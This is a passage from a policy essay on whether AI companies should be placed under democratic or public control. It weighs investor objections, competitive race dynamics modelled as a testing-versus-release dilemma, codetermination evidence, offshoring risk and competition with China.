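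Hansmann explains why investors might object to giving up control. Long-term lenders can't easily stop a firm from gambling with their money or paying it out to its owners, so suppliers of capital often insist on owning the firm themselves. AI developers routinely take large gambles, which should make control especially valuable. Yet Amazon and Google hold shares in Anthropic that carry almost no votes. Investors will apparently give up control to people they trust, though it probably helps that the founders own a large stake in the company, which directors chosen by the public would not.

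A veto would deter investors less if they could predict how it would be used. Suppose a developer borrows $50 billion at 6% a year, and a council can delay a release by at most six months. A full delay would cost $1.5 billion in interest, plus any lost sales. If lenders thought there was a one-in-ten chance of a full delay, the expected interest cost would be $150 million, or 0.3% of the loan, and they could charge a little more to cover the risk. Lenders would find it much harder to price a power to stop any project for any length of time, and that might well keep investors away.

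### Firms fail more often than states

Competition also creates a difficulty for Dahl's comparison between firms and states. González-Ricoy discusses Jeffrey Moriarty's argument that firms face a much tougher environment than states do. Of the American firms that started in 2000, 49.3% failed within five years, whereas states rarely collapse. In a downturn, managers may have to cut pay or renegotiate contracts with suppliers quickly, so Moriarty thinks they need wider powers than public officials do. González-Ricoy adds that voting may be too slow and inefficient for a firm under this pressure.

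He accepts that firms face stiffer competition but thinks the difference is "of degree, not of kind". Governments face emergencies too, and elected managers can have the same powers to act quickly as managers appointed by shareholders. Economists also disagree about whether workplace democracy makes firms less efficient. The history of democratic states supports his point that elected leaders can have such powers. The United States held presidential elections during the Civil War and the Second World War, and its presidents had wide powers to fight both.

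In a footnote, González-Ricoy credits the philosopher Andrew Williams with a stronger version of the objection. Competition between firms not only exists but is arguably good, because firms that fail make room for better ones, while the failure of a state is usually a disaster. González-Ricoy leaves open whether this makes firms and states different in kind.

Williams's point works less well for more dangerous products, because there is less reason to assume that the winner deserved to win. It works well for a bakery that loses customers to a baker with better bread. But if an AI company loses customers because its rival released an untested model, competition has rewarded the company that put strangers at risk.

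### One company, one country or every leading developer

Suppose two AI companies can each test a new model for three more months or release it immediately. If both test, each gets a benefit worth 3. If both release immediately, each gets 2, because an accident becomes more likely. If only one tests, it gets 1 and its rival gets 4 by taking most of the market. Each company does better by releasing immediately, whatever the other does, so both end up with 2. A rule that required both to test would give each 3.

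One Project's *How to Make AI Serve the Public*, a proposal for democratic control of AI, relies on this reasoning. It accepts that no company can slow down alone without losing ground, but argues that binding rules for everyone "change the game". (The numbers assume that both companies fear an accident enough to prefer testing together. A company that thought the danger was imaginary would see only a three-month delay.) How much of the disadvantage remains therefore depends on who has to follow the rule:

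| Who adopts the rule | Who can still move faster | What might reduce the disadvantage |
|---|---|---|
| One company | Every other developer | Using the veto rarely and within a fixed time |
| One country | Foreign developers, and any that move abroad | Applying the rule to every model sold in the country |
| All leading developers | New companies, and anyone who cheats | Inspections and limits on access to chips |

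A company that acts alone is the most exposed to competition. Ovadya and colleagues think it might still benefit, because consulting the public on a few critical decisions would harm it less than a forced break-up or a collapse in public trust. They also suggest that a democratic process could ease a race by signalling good intentions to rivals. This is plausible for a dispute about political bias or sexual content, but less so for a veto that held back the company's best model for six months, since rivals might welcome the signal and release their own models anyway.

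A national law removes the disadvantage against domestic rivals. Codetermination doesn't appear to have held back the countries that adopted it. Jäger and Schoefer report a study of ten major reforms across 14 European democracies, which compared each reforming country with a weighted mix of similar countries that hadn't changed their laws. It found no significant effect on the growth of productivity or of income per person. But the estimates are imprecise, and a delay of a few months could matter in an AI race without showing up in national income.

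Companies might also leave the United States. Phillip Magness, an economist at the Independent Institute, told The Center Square that Sanders's stock tax "could trigger offshoring" and put the companies that stayed "at a competitive disadvantage against the rest of the world". A law that reassigned votes but left profits alone would give investors less reason to move, though founders might go abroad to keep control. If a release rule applied to every model sold in the United States, companies that moved could avoid it only by giving up American customers.

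### China, and the case for going slower

Some American politicians see the AI race mainly as one against China. At a hearing in June 2026, Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, said he wanted AI "developed by American companies with American values rather than ceding leadership to China". He was describing his committee's aims, not responding to a proposal for economic democracy, but his concern applies to one. If economic democracy slowed American companies down and a Chinese company took the lead, Americans would have gained a say in companies that mattered less, and the most important decisions about AI might pass to a company that answered to a one-party state.

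One Project replies that a democratic framework could work without China, because a few democratic states control the supply of advanced chips and already cooperate on restricting exports. It compares this approach to nuclear arms control. But the United States and the Soviet Union were both parties to the treaties that limited their missiles. Restricting chips can slow a rival down, but it can't make the rival test its models or respect anyone's veto. A three-month review would reduce a one-year American lead to nine months, but it could put American developers behind if they were only two months ahead.

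The race argument also depends on the assumption that a slower release is a loss. One Project concedes that democratic control would slow down reckless development and says "that's partly the point". Most Americans in the poll Austin cites would accept slower development for the sake of safety, so many voters might regard a delay as their own choice. A delay can still do harm, for example to patients who wait longer for a treatment the model would have helped to find. The people affected may reasonably accept that harm to avoid a disaster, but if a rival releases an equally dangerous model in the meantime, they face the danger anyway.

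A rule that covered all the leading developers would largely avoid this problem if somebody enforced it, but the developers might enforce it badly by themselves. Hansmann notes that restaurant owners rarely own the fast-food chain whose name they use, although hardware shops often own theirs. He thinks this is probably because a fast-food chain must be ready to expel members who let standards slip, and co-owners find it hard to punish one another. AI companies that jointly ran a safety body might have the same trouble expelling a member that broke the rules, so an outside inspector would probably be more reliable.

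Evidence on codetermination gives little support to the claim that a minority of worker directors drives away capital or makes a country poorer. The objection remains strong against a veto that one company or country adopts while equally capable rivals are not bound by it. No study has tested such a veto, and a company that adopted one could lose its customers and investors without making anyone safer. A rule binding all the leading developers would be the best answer. Until one exists, a company acting alone would lose least by limiting the veto to releases so dangerous that it would be better off waiting even if its rivals didn't.
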